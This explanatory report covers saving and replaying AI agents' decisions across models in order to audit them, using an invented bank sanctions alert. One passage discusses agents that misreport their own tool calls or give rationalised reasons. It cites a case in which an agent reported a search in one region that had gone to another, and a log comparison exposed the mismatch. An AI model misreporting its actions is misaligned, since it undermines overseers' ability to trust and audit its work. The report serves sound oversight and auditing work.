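# Saving and replaying an AI agent's decisions across several models to audit its recommendations

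## What does it mean to save an agent's decision and replay it?

Decision replay is a way to audit an AI agent's recommendations. When a language model produces a recommendation, the organisation stores everything its agent sent to the model. An auditor can later send the same material to that model again, or to other models, and compare the answers. The idea comes from software debugging, where engineers record a program's run so they can replay it. Agents now handle refunds, trades and system outages without a person following each step, so a stored record may be the only way to reconstruct a decision that someone later questions.

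### How an agent reaches a recommendation

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that runs an LLM and lets it use tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the program can run for the model, such as a database lookup or a web search.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, and the same outline fits most agents. The program assembles a text from its standing instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool with certain arguments. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the text,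 and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

The model retains no information between these calls, and Codex resends the whole conversation each time. (OpenAI's interface can keep the history on its servers, but Codex does not use that option.) Whatever shaped the final recommendation was therefore either in the text of the last call or in the model itself, so saving that one call can be enough to replay the decision.

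Engineers use the word *context* for the text of a model call. The context can omit things the agent came across earlier, because models accept only a limited amount of text. When a run gets long, the program may replace older parts with a summary or delete old tool results, as both Bolin and Anthropic describe. If an auditor stores only the original documents from such a run, the record will not show what the model received.

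Documents often enter the context through *retrieval*, a search that picks passages from a larger collection. Some systems search before calling the model and add the closest matches to the context. Others give the model search tools and let it run searches itself. In both cases, if the search returns a different paragraph of the rulebook, the recommendation can change even if the model stays the same.

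### A payment alert

An invented case makes this more concrete. A bank's monitoring system has flagged a payment, and an agent must recommend either "escalate", which sends the alert to a human investigator, or "dismiss", which closes it. The customer is a furniture importer. When the model produces its recommendation, its context contains:

- the bank's instructions, which tell it to review the alert, use the tools, and answer "escalate" or "dismiss" with a short reason;
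- the definitions of three tools: a customer lookup, a sanctions check and a policy search;
- the alert itself: a transfer of €48,500 to a company the importer has never paid before, above the bank's €25,000 limit for new payees;
- the customer profile: an account open for six years, a medium risk rating, and supplier payments that usually run between €5,000 and €20,000;
- the result of the sanctions check: no match for the payee, but a partial match between the name of one of its directors and a name on a sanctions list, with no date of birth to settle the matter;
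- a policy extract, under which a partial match calls for escalation unless the file gives "reasonable grounds" to treat it as a coincidence;
- the model's own earlier requests for the lookup, the check and the search.

The model recommends "escalate". Two competent compliance officers could disagree about this file, because it is unclear whether six quiet years count as reasonable grounds.

The closest real counterpart is a test task in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026). An agent reviews 50 synthetic transaction alerts using a sanctions check, a customer profile and a risk score, and labels each alert "escalate", "dismiss" or "investigate".

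The *decision point* is the moment in an agent's run when the model produces the recommendation being audited. In the bank's case, this is the last model call, after the policy extract has come back. The *saved state* is everything the agent sent to the model at that point, including the tool definitions, along with the settings and the model's identifier. The *source model* made the original recommendation. The *replay model* receives the saved state later and may be the source model again.

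### Why the same input can give a different answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the result as a list of numbers between zero and one that sum to one. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats.

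Suppose that for the bank's file the probabilities work out at 0.8 for "escalate" and 0.2 for "dismiss". Then about one run in five would have dismissed the alert, with not a comma of the context changed. (Real runs are messier than this. The model usually writes out reasons before its verdict, and an unlikely word early on can steer everything after it.)

A setting called temperature controls how often the random draw picks less probable tokens. At zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that hosted models' outputs still vary at zero, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) documents reasoning models that reject or ignore the setting.

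Replaying an agent's decision differs from replaying ordinary software, and the older technique helps show why. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that came out of Mozilla's effort to debug its Firefox browser. Some bugs appear in one run and vanish in the next, which makes them hard to fix. rr relies on processors being "mostly deterministic", meaning that the same instructions on the same data give the same result, so it doesn't need to store every step of a run. It records what enters the program from outside, such as the contents of a file, and the few unpredictable things inside, such as the timing of switches between tasks. On replay, rr supplies the recorded contents instead of opening the file again, and the processor recomputes the rest. If the recording caught everything unpredictable, the second run matches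 the first in almost every detail.

A replay of an agent's decision can either run the model again, like other computation, or reuse its recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) points out that a model call is not in general a deterministic function of its inputs, so the system it presents records the model's responses along with those of the tools. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, likewise records all of an agent's network traffic and reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays with outbound network access cut off.

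An exact reconstruction from stored responses doesn't help the bank's auditor, because it returns the saved "escalate" without any model looking at the file again. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reasonably objects that people use "replay" for both this reconstruction and a fresh call to a live model. Auditing a recommendation requires the fresh call. Each such replay is a single draw, so one "dismiss" from the source model may reflect only the one-in-five chance of that answer. The variation can be modest, though. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) reports decision agreement above 94% when GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a set of financial cases.

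### Frozen replays and live reruns

Parts of an agent system other than the model can also change. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists prompts, tools, retrieved documents and software versions as parts that drift separately, and any of them could be the cause when an output looks wrong.

Suppose the bank does a *live rerun* six weeks later, running its agent on the importer's alert again and letting it call the real tools. By then the sanctions list may include the missing date of birth, and the customer profile may show two more payments to the same company. If the agent now recommends "dismiss", the auditor cannot tell whether the new information changed the recommendation or the model gives different answers even when the information is the same. A live rerun is therefore a poor way to examine a past recommendation, though it is the right choice when the bank wants to know what its agent would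 recommend today.

In a *frozen replay*, tool and retrieval results come from the record. The replay model receives the original sanctions result, including the partial match, so the auditor can rule out changed data as an explanation for a different answer. Replaying the decision point is simple because the saved text already contains these results, and one call to the model may be enough. It becomes harder if, instead of answering, the replay model makes a tool call that the source model never made, such as a company-register lookup. Khatchadourian notes that a canned list of responses cannot handle this, and that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for calls with no matching response.

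Recorded tool results help only if the replay software supplies them during the replay. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a mode of NovaFabric that served the model's responses from storage, only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads finished. He traced the failures to the system not supplying stored tool responses as well.

### What people use a replay for

Replay is closest to rr when it is used to reproduce a fault. Chawla and Koul (2026) explain in *Chronicle* that running the agent again seldom reproduces a failure because the model's output varies, the tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how often a step runs. In one of their test incidents, a request to sell about $1,000 worth of stock reaches an order tool that treats the figure as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth. Their system supplies the model's first output from the record, then runs a repaired order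 tool and the steps after it live. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the repaired one.

A log would have shown the bad order but given the engineers no way to try out the repair. A benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks for scoring systems, might never have included this particular mistake. What changes in such a test is the code around the model, while the model output that led to the bad order stays fixed. (All six of their incidents use simulated model calls, so the tests demonstrate the mechanism and leave open how it would fare with a hosted model.)

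A company that wants to replace its model has no logs of how a model it has never run would handle its cases. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose "mock replay", which gives recorded production cases to a new model or prompt without touching the live systems. They want to use it to check, for example, whether a new prompt would lead to systematically different reasoning across 200 past incidents. The paper is mainly about the design, and they describe the wider empirical validation as ongoing.

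The bank could do the same with 200 old alerts and list the ones where the new model decides differently from the old one. It could also run both models on a benchmark, which has an answer key that old alerts usually lack. But the benchmark wouldn't include the bank's own policy wording or its incomplete customer files. The replay tests the models on the bank's real work, but without an answer key the bank can only use differences between them to choose which alerts to review, not to determine which model was right.

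Auditing a past recommendation starts from a single case. Say the importer complains that the escalation held up its payment for nine days. The log shows that the model recommended "escalate" and gave the partial match as its reason. But logs may not settle even plain facts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent that appears to have sent the same payment instruction twice. A transcript usually cannot establish whether the payment tool ran twice or one run left two visible records.

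Even a flawless log describes only one run, so it cannot show whether the same model would have dismissed the alert if run again, or whether other models would apply "reasonable grounds" differently. A benchmark does not help much either, because a model that handles 95% of standard alerts correctly could still have got the importer's alert wrong.

A replay repeats the decision on the same importer's file. The auditor might send the saved state to the source model and two other models, twenty times each, and count the answers. If the source model returns "escalate" sixteen times and "dismiss" four times, the importer's nine-day wait probably depended partly on chance. Nobody could have learned this from the log of the original run.

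## What has to be saved?

The auditor's twenty replays of the importer's alert depend on what the bank stored on the day of the decision. If the bank waits until the complaint arrives to collect this material, some of it will have changed. The most important item is the exact request that the agent's program sent for the final model call. The rest of the record shows where the parts of that request came from and what the program did with the model's answer.

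A short record for the alert might look like this. The names and values are fictional, and a real record would hold the longer texts in full.

| Field | Content for the importer's alert |
|---|---|
| Decision point | alert 7731, fourth model call of the run, 3 August 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Request | complete text and settings as sent to the provider, 5,900 tokens |
| System prompt | the bank's instructions, version 12 |
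| Tool definitions | customer lookup, sanctions check and policy search, each with its description and argument format |
| Retrieved passage | query "partial sanctions match, company director"; rank 1 of 6 results, the only one passed to the model; full text of paragraph 4.3, including the words "reasonable grounds" |
| Tool calls | customer lookup: customer number in, profile out; sanctions check: names of payee and directors in, partial match for one director out, no date of birth |
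| Memory | none sent |
| Settings sent | output limit 1,000 tokens; no temperature; no seed |
| Model | requested "model-a"; reported "model-a-2026-06-18" |
| Model output | full text, ending in "escalate"; not cut off by the output limit |
| Parser output | "escalate" |
| Retries and errors | first sanctions check timed out after 10 seconds, second attempt returned the result above; no repeated model calls |

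### The fields one by one

Saving the bank's prompt template and the alert is not enough, even though the program builds the request from them, because agent programs also add text of their own. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a software package for running controlled experiments on agents. TRACE is built on Pi, an open-source agent program that by default loads any instruction files and add-ons it finds on the computer. Hagar switched this off so that a researcher's personal setup would not affect an experiment, and TRACE records whatever each session did load.

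TRACE also logs the context before each model call and, separately, the serialized request sent to the provider. Both are useful because the program has to convert the context into each provider's request format, and the conversion can introduce errors. Without the serialized request, the auditor cannot establish what the model received and has to guess at it in every later comparison.

The *system prompt* (the standing instructions) and the tool definitions are already in the request, but storing them in separate fields as well makes the records searchable. If the bank discovers a mistake in version 12 of its instructions, it can then find the recommendations the mistake could have affected. If someone asks why the agent never consulted the company register, the tool definitions show whether it had a tool for doing so. The wording of a definition also matters. Hagar cites experiments in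 which a longer or more favourable description made models pick a tool more often.

The full text of a retrieved passage shows which rule the model was applying. If the right rule is missing, the saved query and search rank help explain why. A badly worded query suggests the model was at fault, since it wrote the query. If the query was good but the right paragraph ranked fourth, the problem was probably the search system or the bank's decision to pass on only the top result.

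The record should include the arguments of each tool call, which are easy to neglect because the results look more informative. If the model misspelled the payee's name or left out its directors, a clean sanctions check would mean very little, and nobody could tell from the result alone. The record should also include the result word for word, because "Partial match, no date of birth" and "possible match" might lead a model to different recommendations.

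*Memory* here means notes that an agent keeps from earlier sessions and adds to later contexts. Hagar used TRACE to measure how much such notes can affect a model's answers. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using the same fixed search results, either with no memory or with a short note about the user. A note naming a publisher the user likes raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the note described a user who distrusts mainstream media, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy claim in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without the note. The three OpenAI models never cited one of these articles. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

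Choosing news sources is a different task from judging payments, so the sizes of these effects do not apply to the bank. The effects are still a good reason to store the memory text, and to write "none sent" when there was none. Otherwise an auditor could not rule out that an old note, say about this customer's temper, had influenced the recommendation.

The record should show the settings the program sent, which may differ from those the bank configured because software between the agent and the provider can drop a setting. If the program sent no temperature, the provider's default applied, and "not sent" is more accurate than a number someone looks up later. Without these settings, an auditor whose replay returns "dismiss" cannot tell whether the model's answers vary or the replay ran under different settings.

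The model's name needs two entries because a provider can point a name such as "model-a" at a newer version without the customer changing anything. TRACE stores both the identifier the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. If the bank had kept only the requested identifier, the auditor might replay the alert on a newer version and mistake any difference in the result for the source model's own variation.

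After the model answers, a part of the bank's program called the *parser* turns the text into a label. A parser that searches for the word "dismiss", for example, would wrongly close an alert even if the model had written "I would not dismiss this". The record needs the original text as well as the label so that the auditor can tell a bad recommendation from a misread one. It should also show whether the answer hit the output limit, because an answer that was cut off mid-argument may not contain a real verdict.

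Retries can change a recommendation even when every call works as intended. Suppose the bank's program rejects answers that lack a reason and calls the model again until one passes, and the model leaves out the reason in half of its "dismiss" answers but only a tenth of its "escalate" answers. With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 for "escalate" and 0.2 for "dismiss", the first answer is an accepted "escalate" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and an accepted "dismiss" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The system then escalates in 0.72 / 0.82, or about 88%, of cases, although the model alone would escalate in 80%. An auditor who sees only the accepted answers would attribute the 88% rate entirely to the model.

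Failed tool calls need similar care. In Jarmak's example, an agent asks a service to open a support ticket. The service opens the ticket, but the agent's program crashes before it stores the reply. She recommends typed events, with separate entries for sending a request and storing its result, so that a missing result is visible. She also warns that a crash can erase records that a program holds in memory and writes to disk in batches, so the bank needs to store the record before anyone acts on the recommendation.

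### Why identifiers are not enough

Storing the text of paragraph 4.3 with every alert looks wasteful, because the bank's rulebook is already in its document system. Each alert could instead store only the reference "policy 4.3".

Suppose the compliance department rewrites paragraph 4.3 three weeks after the decision, so that a partial match always calls for escalation. An auditor who fetches the paragraph then gets wording that the source model never had when it made the decision. The replays run without errors, the model returns "escalate" in all twenty, and the auditor concludes that chance played no part in the importer's nine-day wait. Under the old wording, the model would have dismissed the alert in four of the twenty.

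If the document system keeps every old version unchanged, an identifier with a version number leads back to the right document. But the model may not have received the whole document, because search software cuts documents into passages and sometimes shortens them. In Hagar's experiment, the search tool returned only a title, a web address and a 40-word excerpt for each article, and the model had to open the page to read more. Someone with only a list of article identifiers could easily assume that the model had the full texts of all ten articles in its context.

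Repeating the search doesn't help much either, because the collection may have grown and the ranking may have changed. The bank would be relying on both the document store and the search software to work exactly as they did on 3 August.

Memory is harder still to reconstruct. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent whose program builds a new memory text for every cycle of work. The text is limited to 8,000 characters by default, and the program shortens or drops low-priority parts to make it fit. Confidence in a stored fact also decays with age, from *c*₀ at the start to *c*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* days, where the half-life *h* is 30 days by default. A fact stored at 0.8 would fall to about 0.30 after six weeks. The program also adds the current time and the number of waiting inputs.

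Brady's system never overwrites its stored facts in normal operation, and he argues that an operator can reconstruct any decision from them. His evidence comes from one installation with one operator over 23 days. But recovering the same memory text would require running the old version of the assembly program with the clock and the queue set to their earlier values. Saving the 8,000 characters when the program sends them is far easier.

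### What ordinary logs leave out

Many agent systems already store checkpoints or traces. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot that lets a program resume after a crash. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves one at every step. Vispute and Kadam define the checkpoint's contents as the message history, certain framework-specific values, and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. That comes close to a saved state, but their definition does not list tool definitions, model settings or a model identifier, so a bank would have to check whether its own checkpoints include them. Vispute and Kadam also note that LangGraph's "time travel" feature, which restarts a run from an earlier checkpoint, continues against live systems, so everything after the restart is what this report calls a live rerun.

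A *trace* is a timed record of the operations in a run, such as model calls and tool calls, with their durations and token counts. The entry for each operation is called a *span*. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for this data so that tools from different makers can exchange it. For each model call, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation and the provider, as well as the requested model and the seed (a number that makes repeated results more likely) when available. It recommends recording the temperature, the reported model and the reason the output ended.

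Nearly everything else on the bank's list is "opt-in": the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, the tool definitions, the tool arguments and results, the search query and the retrieved documents. By default, a program that follows the conventions records no instructions, inputs or outputs. An auditor with a default trace would know that a call took place on 3 August, which model it went to and how many tokens it used, but would have nothing to replay.

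This default makes sense because the texts are often large and may contain personal data, and engineers looking for slow calls rarely need them. For production systems that face these problems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access rules, and putting a reference to it in the trace. That would suit the bank, as long as nobody can alter the stored content later.

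Turning on the opt-in fields doesn't guarantee a usable record either. The conventions allow software to filter or truncate messages, so a record with every field filled in can still be missing half of the customer profile. For retrieved documents, the minimum in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the list of individual fields, is an identifier and a relevance score, so the problem in paragraph 4.3 recurs. In mid-2026 the list also had no field for reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Hagar set it to medium for all six models.

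These conventions may change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. The advice on tool definitions has already changed. The older text advised against recording them by default, while the later list advises only against recording their non-required properties.

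Jarmak points out that two tools may both record that a model call occurred and still be unable to reconstruct how it changed the state of the work. She advises starting from the shared names and adding documented fields for whatever replay requires. One field she adds is a branch identifier, which keeps a replay's events separate from those of the original run, so that a "dismiss" from an October replay cannot end up in the history of a decision made in August.

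### Recording the agent's reasons

The record described so far contains the agent's reasons only where the model wrote them down. Vispute and Kadam propose an Agent Execution Record, which collects them at every step. With each tool call, the agent fills in an *intent* (why it chose this action), an *observation* (what it concluded from the result) and an *inference* (how that conclusion affects its next move). The record also keeps successive versions of the agent's plan, the steps that support its verdict and the explanations it rejected.

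The running example is an agent that investigates a database failure. It first confirms that the database's network name resolves correctly, which rules out name resolution as the cause. It then finds that one of three servers is not accepting connections. In the inference field, the agent records that this explains the failure but not its underlying cause. It revises its plan to examine that server and finds that it has run out of memory. For the bank's sanctions check, the three fields might read "find out whether the payee or its directors are on a list", "partial match, identity unsettled" and "look up the policy on partial matches".

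Vispute and Kadam argue that an auditor could not, in general, recover these fields later from checkpoints, even with every checkpoint and the full text of every model response. Two agents with different intents may make identical tool calls. For example, both may run the same check on the same servers, one because it is working through the system layer by layer and the other because it noticed a telltale code in the error message. The model's response may not contain the reason, and even when it does, the wording will vary so much from run to run that a program could not reliably sort a thousand responses into comparable fields. Vispute and Kadam claim that the extracted results would be too unstable for comparisons across many runs, not that extraction is logically impossible.

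The agent itself writes the three fields. Vispute and Kadam concede that it may give a neat account that doesn't match how it reached the decision, or fill the form with plausible phrases that carry no information. This somewhat weakens their case, because one of their arguments against extracting reasons from a model's responses is that a stated reason may be a rationalisation. The form makes reasons easier to count and compare, but it doesn't make them more truthful, since a reason the model enters there can be a rationalisation too.

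They answer that doctors' notes and legal opinions are also self-reported and still useful, and that a company can check the agent's stated confidence against experts' judgement. That seems fair for studying large numbers of cases. It is less reassuring for an audit across models, because they also list as a risk that model families explain themselves differently. Two models could record different inferences for the importer's alert merely because they write differently.

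Another drawback is that the prompt has to ask for the fields, which changes the model's instructions and so affects the decision itself. Vispute and Kadam think this often improves the responses. Even if they are right, a bank that adds the fields is changing its agent and should compare the agent's recommendations before and after.

Their stronger reply to the objection is a check on what the agent did, which doesn't depend on its own account. Three pieces of software collect evidence separately:

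- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response that passes through. (This applies to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools.)
- A trap in the command shell logs each command before it runs.
- A watcher logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but not modify them. After the session, a script compares them with the agent's own record. It checks for calls that the agent left out or made up, and for tool names and inputs that don't match. It then gives a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. In the bank's case, the comparison would reveal an agent that claimed to have checked the directors but had sent only the company's name.

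A high fidelity score shows that the agent reported its actions correctly, but the stated intent, observation and inference remain the agent's own account, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge. The check matters less if the surrounding program, rather than the model, writes the log of tool calls, as in TRACE. It is most useful for agents that keep their own records or run shell commands.

Vispute and Kadam estimate that a ten-step investigation takes up about 560 kilobytes when saved as checkpoints and 25 to 130 kilobytes as an Agent Execution Record. These illustrative figures come from a stylised case, and Vispute and Kadam present them as motivation, not as a validated result. The paper reports no replay results, only a plan to replay 50 recorded incidents.

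The three reason fields are optional for a frozen replay, because the replay model receives the saved request and generates its own reasons. The saved reasons can later help a reviewer find the step where two runs began to diverge.

### What a customer of a hosted model cannot save

A bank that uses a model over the internet can store what it sends and what comes back, but not anything that stays on the provider's side.

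Sometimes this includes part of the conversation. OpenTelemetry's conventions mention services that keep the history on their own servers, such as Amazon's Bedrock agent sessions and OpenAI's Assistant threads. A request to such a service may contain little more than the latest message and a conversation identifier, so the bank could save the whole request and still be missing almost all of the context. It can avoid this by sending the full history with each call, as Codex does.

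Hidden reasoning is a harder problem. Many current models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and a provider may return only a summary of it or nothing at all. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the number of reasoning tokens. From a count of 1,900, the auditor could tell that the model worked on the importer's file at some length, but not whether it considered the six quiet years. The missing reasoning does not prevent a replay, because the replay model does its own reasoning. But if the provider carries hidden reasoning from earlier calls into the last one, the saved text is no longer the model's complete input.

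Providers can also add their own instructions, or run tools such as web search on their servers and return only the finished answer. Hagar notes that commercial products may offer memory settings but seldom let users fully control or see the underlying memory system. TRACE avoids the problem by using an agent program that the researcher controls, and it does not try to reproduce products such as Codex or Claude Code. If a provider changes its hidden instructions between August and October, the auditor may get a different answer to an identical request and be unable to find out why.

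With a hosted model, the bank also never holds the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the provider retires the source model, the auditor can still send the saved state to other models, but nobody outside the provider can find out how often the original would have dismissed the alert. The bank therefore has to run the repeats while the model is still available, which for its riskiest alerts may mean in the same week as the decision. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights, the bank can keep a copy instead.

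## How is a saved state run on a different model?

With the importer's file stored in full, the auditor can give the case to a model that had no part in the original decision. Sending the request takes seconds, but it is harder to make sure that the new model receives the same case in its own provider's format and that the replay doesn't trigger any actions in the bank's live systems.

### Replaying one decision

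For alert 7731, the procedure has six steps:

1. Load the saved state and check that it is complete. If the record only refers to stored documents, fetch the exact versions.
2. Cut the conversation just before the recommendation. The saved request already ends there, but a checkpoint or transcript may also contain the source model's answer. A replay model that reads "escalate" at the end of the file may simply go along with it.
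3. Translate the request into the format of the replay model's provider.
4. Block side effects, so that neither a tool call nor the new recommendation changes anything outside the replay.
5. Send the request several times, each time as a fresh conversation, so that no run can see the answers of the others.
6. Parse each answer with the same rules and store it with its full text, the translated request and the model's reported identifier. An answer without a verdict gets its own category.

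*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) formalizes this. The exact state from which an agent decides at step *k* is *s*ₖ: the system prompt, the tool definitions and the full message history. The action is a random draw from π(· | *s*ₖ), where π is the model. Swapping the model means drawing from a different π with the same *s*ₖ. Since each draw can differ, Shah continues the run many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. Shah validates the method on small synthetic cases with known answers, none of which involves swapping models.

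It helps to replay the saved state unchanged on the source model first. ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to the replay tool Kitaru, recommends doing this before any replay with a different model. If the unchanged replay takes a wildly different path or gets a different evaluation, the guide advises stopping, because the run depends on something the recording lacks. That makes sense when a tool result is missing, but it is too strict for a single verdict, which may differ by chance even when the recording is fine. The auditor needs several unchanged replays to tell chance variation from an incomplete recording.

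The bank's three tools only read data, so the main risk of side effects comes from the recommendation itself. In normal operation, "escalate" opens a case for a human investigator, and twenty replays could open twenty cases, so the replay program has to stop after the parser. Agents with more powerful tools need more protection. ZenML warns that Kitaru passes tool calls to the live tools by default, so replaying a run that contains a refund refunds the customer's card again. Khatchadourian points out that if a test uses a simulated environment that tools can modify, the experimenter should reset it between attempts.

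NovaFabric sorts tools into six classes: no effect, read-only, writes that are harmless to repeat, other writes, effects on outside systems, and unknown. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains in an October 2026 report on the system that a call with no matching result in the record runs live only if the operator has permitted its class. The software treats every call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as unknown. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so a bank would still want to restrict the replay program's network access to the model provider.

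### Translating the request

Providers format the same kinds of content differently. Some take the system prompt as a message with its own role, while others take it in a separate field. Some put tool results in a message marked as coming from a tool, while others put them in the user's turn. Tool definitions also vary, and one provider may reject an argument format that another accepts, such as a field that takes either a number or text. Renaming fields does no harm, but if the converter moves the bank's instructions from the system prompt into the user's message, the replay model may give them less weight.

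The converter usually has to leave out hidden reasoning from earlier calls, because providers often return it encrypted or signed for use only with their own models. The replay model therefore lacks the earlier reasoning about the customer profile that the source model still has. Where the provider allows it, the auditor can remove this reasoning from the source model's input too and check whether that model's escalation rate changes.

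The importer's request has 5,900 tokens and fits any current model, but a long investigation may exceed the replay model's limit. Model families also split text into tokens differently, so the same file can have more tokens for one model than for another. If the program drops the oldest messages to make room, it may drop the alert. The auditor should either exclude such cases or shorten the text once and give the shortened version to every model, including the source model.

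Some models reject settings that others accept, such as temperature. Reasoning effort comes in levels such as "medium", but nobody has calibrated one provider's "medium" against another's. The auditor is therefore comparing each model together with its settings, and the record should list both.

A mistake in converting the saved state can look like a difference in judgement between models. Suppose the sanctions tool returns "no match" for the payee and "partial match, no date of birth" for the director, but the converter keeps only the first result. The replay model then receives a clean sanctions check and recommends "dismiss" in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 for the source model. The auditor reports that the new model is far more lenient, when its recommendation was sensible for the incomplete file it received.

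The output limit can cause a similar error in the other direction. The bank allows 1,000 tokens per answer. The source model's provider doesn't count hidden reasoning towards this limit, but suppose the new provider does. Six of the new model's twenty answers then break off before the verdict, and the bank's program treats a missing verdict as "escalate" to be safe. Of the other fourteen answers, seven escalate. The program reports 13 escalations in 20 runs, or 65%, although the model escalated in only 50% of the runs it finished. The 50% may also be misleading, because the unfinished runs are the ones in which the model reasoned longest.

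*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) documents a formatting fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. These models write their reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate channels. The software occasionally decoded a turn as a tool call with no arguments, or with leftover formatting code in its name. The agent received both as ordinary tool outcomes. The fault showed up in the server's cache statistics, which indicated that the agent's text no longer matched what the server had stored. In the bank's agent, a sanctions check sent without any names might return no match, and the "dismiss" that followed would look like the model's own judgement.

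Comparing the saved and translated requests field by field catches missing text. BeamWeaver, a software library that can replay recorded provider traffic, similarly compares the full content of each request with the recording, so a test fails if, for example, the tools or the reasoning settings are missing.

Detecting subtler effects of the format requires a control run. The auditor can rewrite the whole file as one plain document, with tool calls and results as labelled paragraphs, and give it to both models. If the source model escalates in 16 of 20 runs with the original format but in only 6 of 20 with the plain document, the format alone has a large effect, and the auditor should compare the two models on the plain document. The drawback is that neither model receives the file in the form it would have in production.

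### Replaying a whole run

A replay of the last call shows what another model would recommend from the evidence that the source model gathered, but not which evidence the other model would have gathered itself. To find that out, the auditor restarts the agent from the alert with the other model and answers its tool calls from the record. The other model might word its policy search differently or run a second one.

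Replaying the whole run is closer to what would happen if the bank switched models. It also avoids *inherited history*, which is earlier turns in the saved state that the source model wrote. But if the verdict changes, the auditor cannot immediately tell whether the new model judged the evidence differently or collected different evidence. When a customer complains about one decision, replaying the last call gives a clearer answer.

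A live run can also start from the middle of a recorded one. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which restarts a system of several cooperating agents and supplies the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen point. At each call, SymTrace checks that the request's position and content match the record, and it ends the replay if they don't. After the chosen point, everything runs live.

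Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero throughout. The same failure came back in 80.78% of the replays that started from a recorded beginning, compared with 67.97% when they reran the whole task. Almost one replay in five did not reproduce the failure even though the model was unchanged, so an auditor who swaps the model partway through a run can't attribute every later change to the new model.

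### How replay software finds a recorded answer

When replaying a whole run, the software must check whether the record contains an answer to each new request. It usually does this with a *hash*, a short code computed from a text. Identical texts give the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. The software stores each recorded answer under the hash of its request. During the replay, it hashes each new request and looks for the same code.

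Two requests can mean the same thing but differ in some characters, so the software *normalises* them before comparing them, for example by putting the fields in a fixed order. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) reports that the company's agent program also normalises the random identifiers that OpenAI generates for tool calls, because comparing them unchanged would break the replay.

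Designers also have to choose which parts of a request go into the hash. *The Log is the Agent* presents ActiveGraph, a system that stores everything an agent does as a sequence of events. For a model call, ActiveGraph hashes the system message, user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. For a tool call, it hashes the tool's name and arguments. If the bank corrects one comma in its instructions, the hash of the model call changes and no longer matches the stored response. Switching to a new model has the same effect, because the model identifier changes.

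These misses protect the auditor from mistaking an old answer for a new one. Bernstein, another agent tool with a replay function, used to match model calls by model and prompt alone, so a replay at a different temperature would have received the old answer without any warning. Its developers later added the provider, the temperature and the output limit, so older recordings no longer match and users have to record their runs again. If a tool's hash omitted even the model's name, the auditor could ask a new model about the importer and get back the source model's stored "escalate".

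The same request can also occur twice in one run. The importer's record contains two identical sanctions checks, one that timed out and one that succeeded. For repeated model calls, Bernstein returns the stored responses in their recorded order, and the same rule would work for the bank's tools.

Some replay tools only look up recorded answers. One is agrepl, the program behind the 250 perfect replays, which uses a matching function to find the recorded answer to each request. With no model running, the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

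Perfect fidelity, or 1.0 on Mudasiru's scale, means only that the replays matched the recording. A terrible recommendation can also score 1.0, and the score doesn't predict what a new model would do with the importer's file. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proves that replay gives the original result under certain conditions, defines fidelity just as narrowly, as consistency with the recorded context and not with the outside world at the time of the replay.

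Docker suggests recording one run with an expensive model and then trying a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against the recording, at no further cost. This has the same limit. It can show whether the surrounding program still works, but not how the model would respond to new instructions, because every answer comes from the old run. Docker does advise users to record again when the instructions change significantly.

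ActiveGraph's permissive mode is closer than its strict mode to the frozen replay that a cross-model audit needs. Permissive mode returns a stored response when the hash matches and makes a new call when an edited prompt changes the hash. Strict mode stops at the first event that differs from the log, so it can verify that an old run is reproducible but would stop at the first call to a new model.

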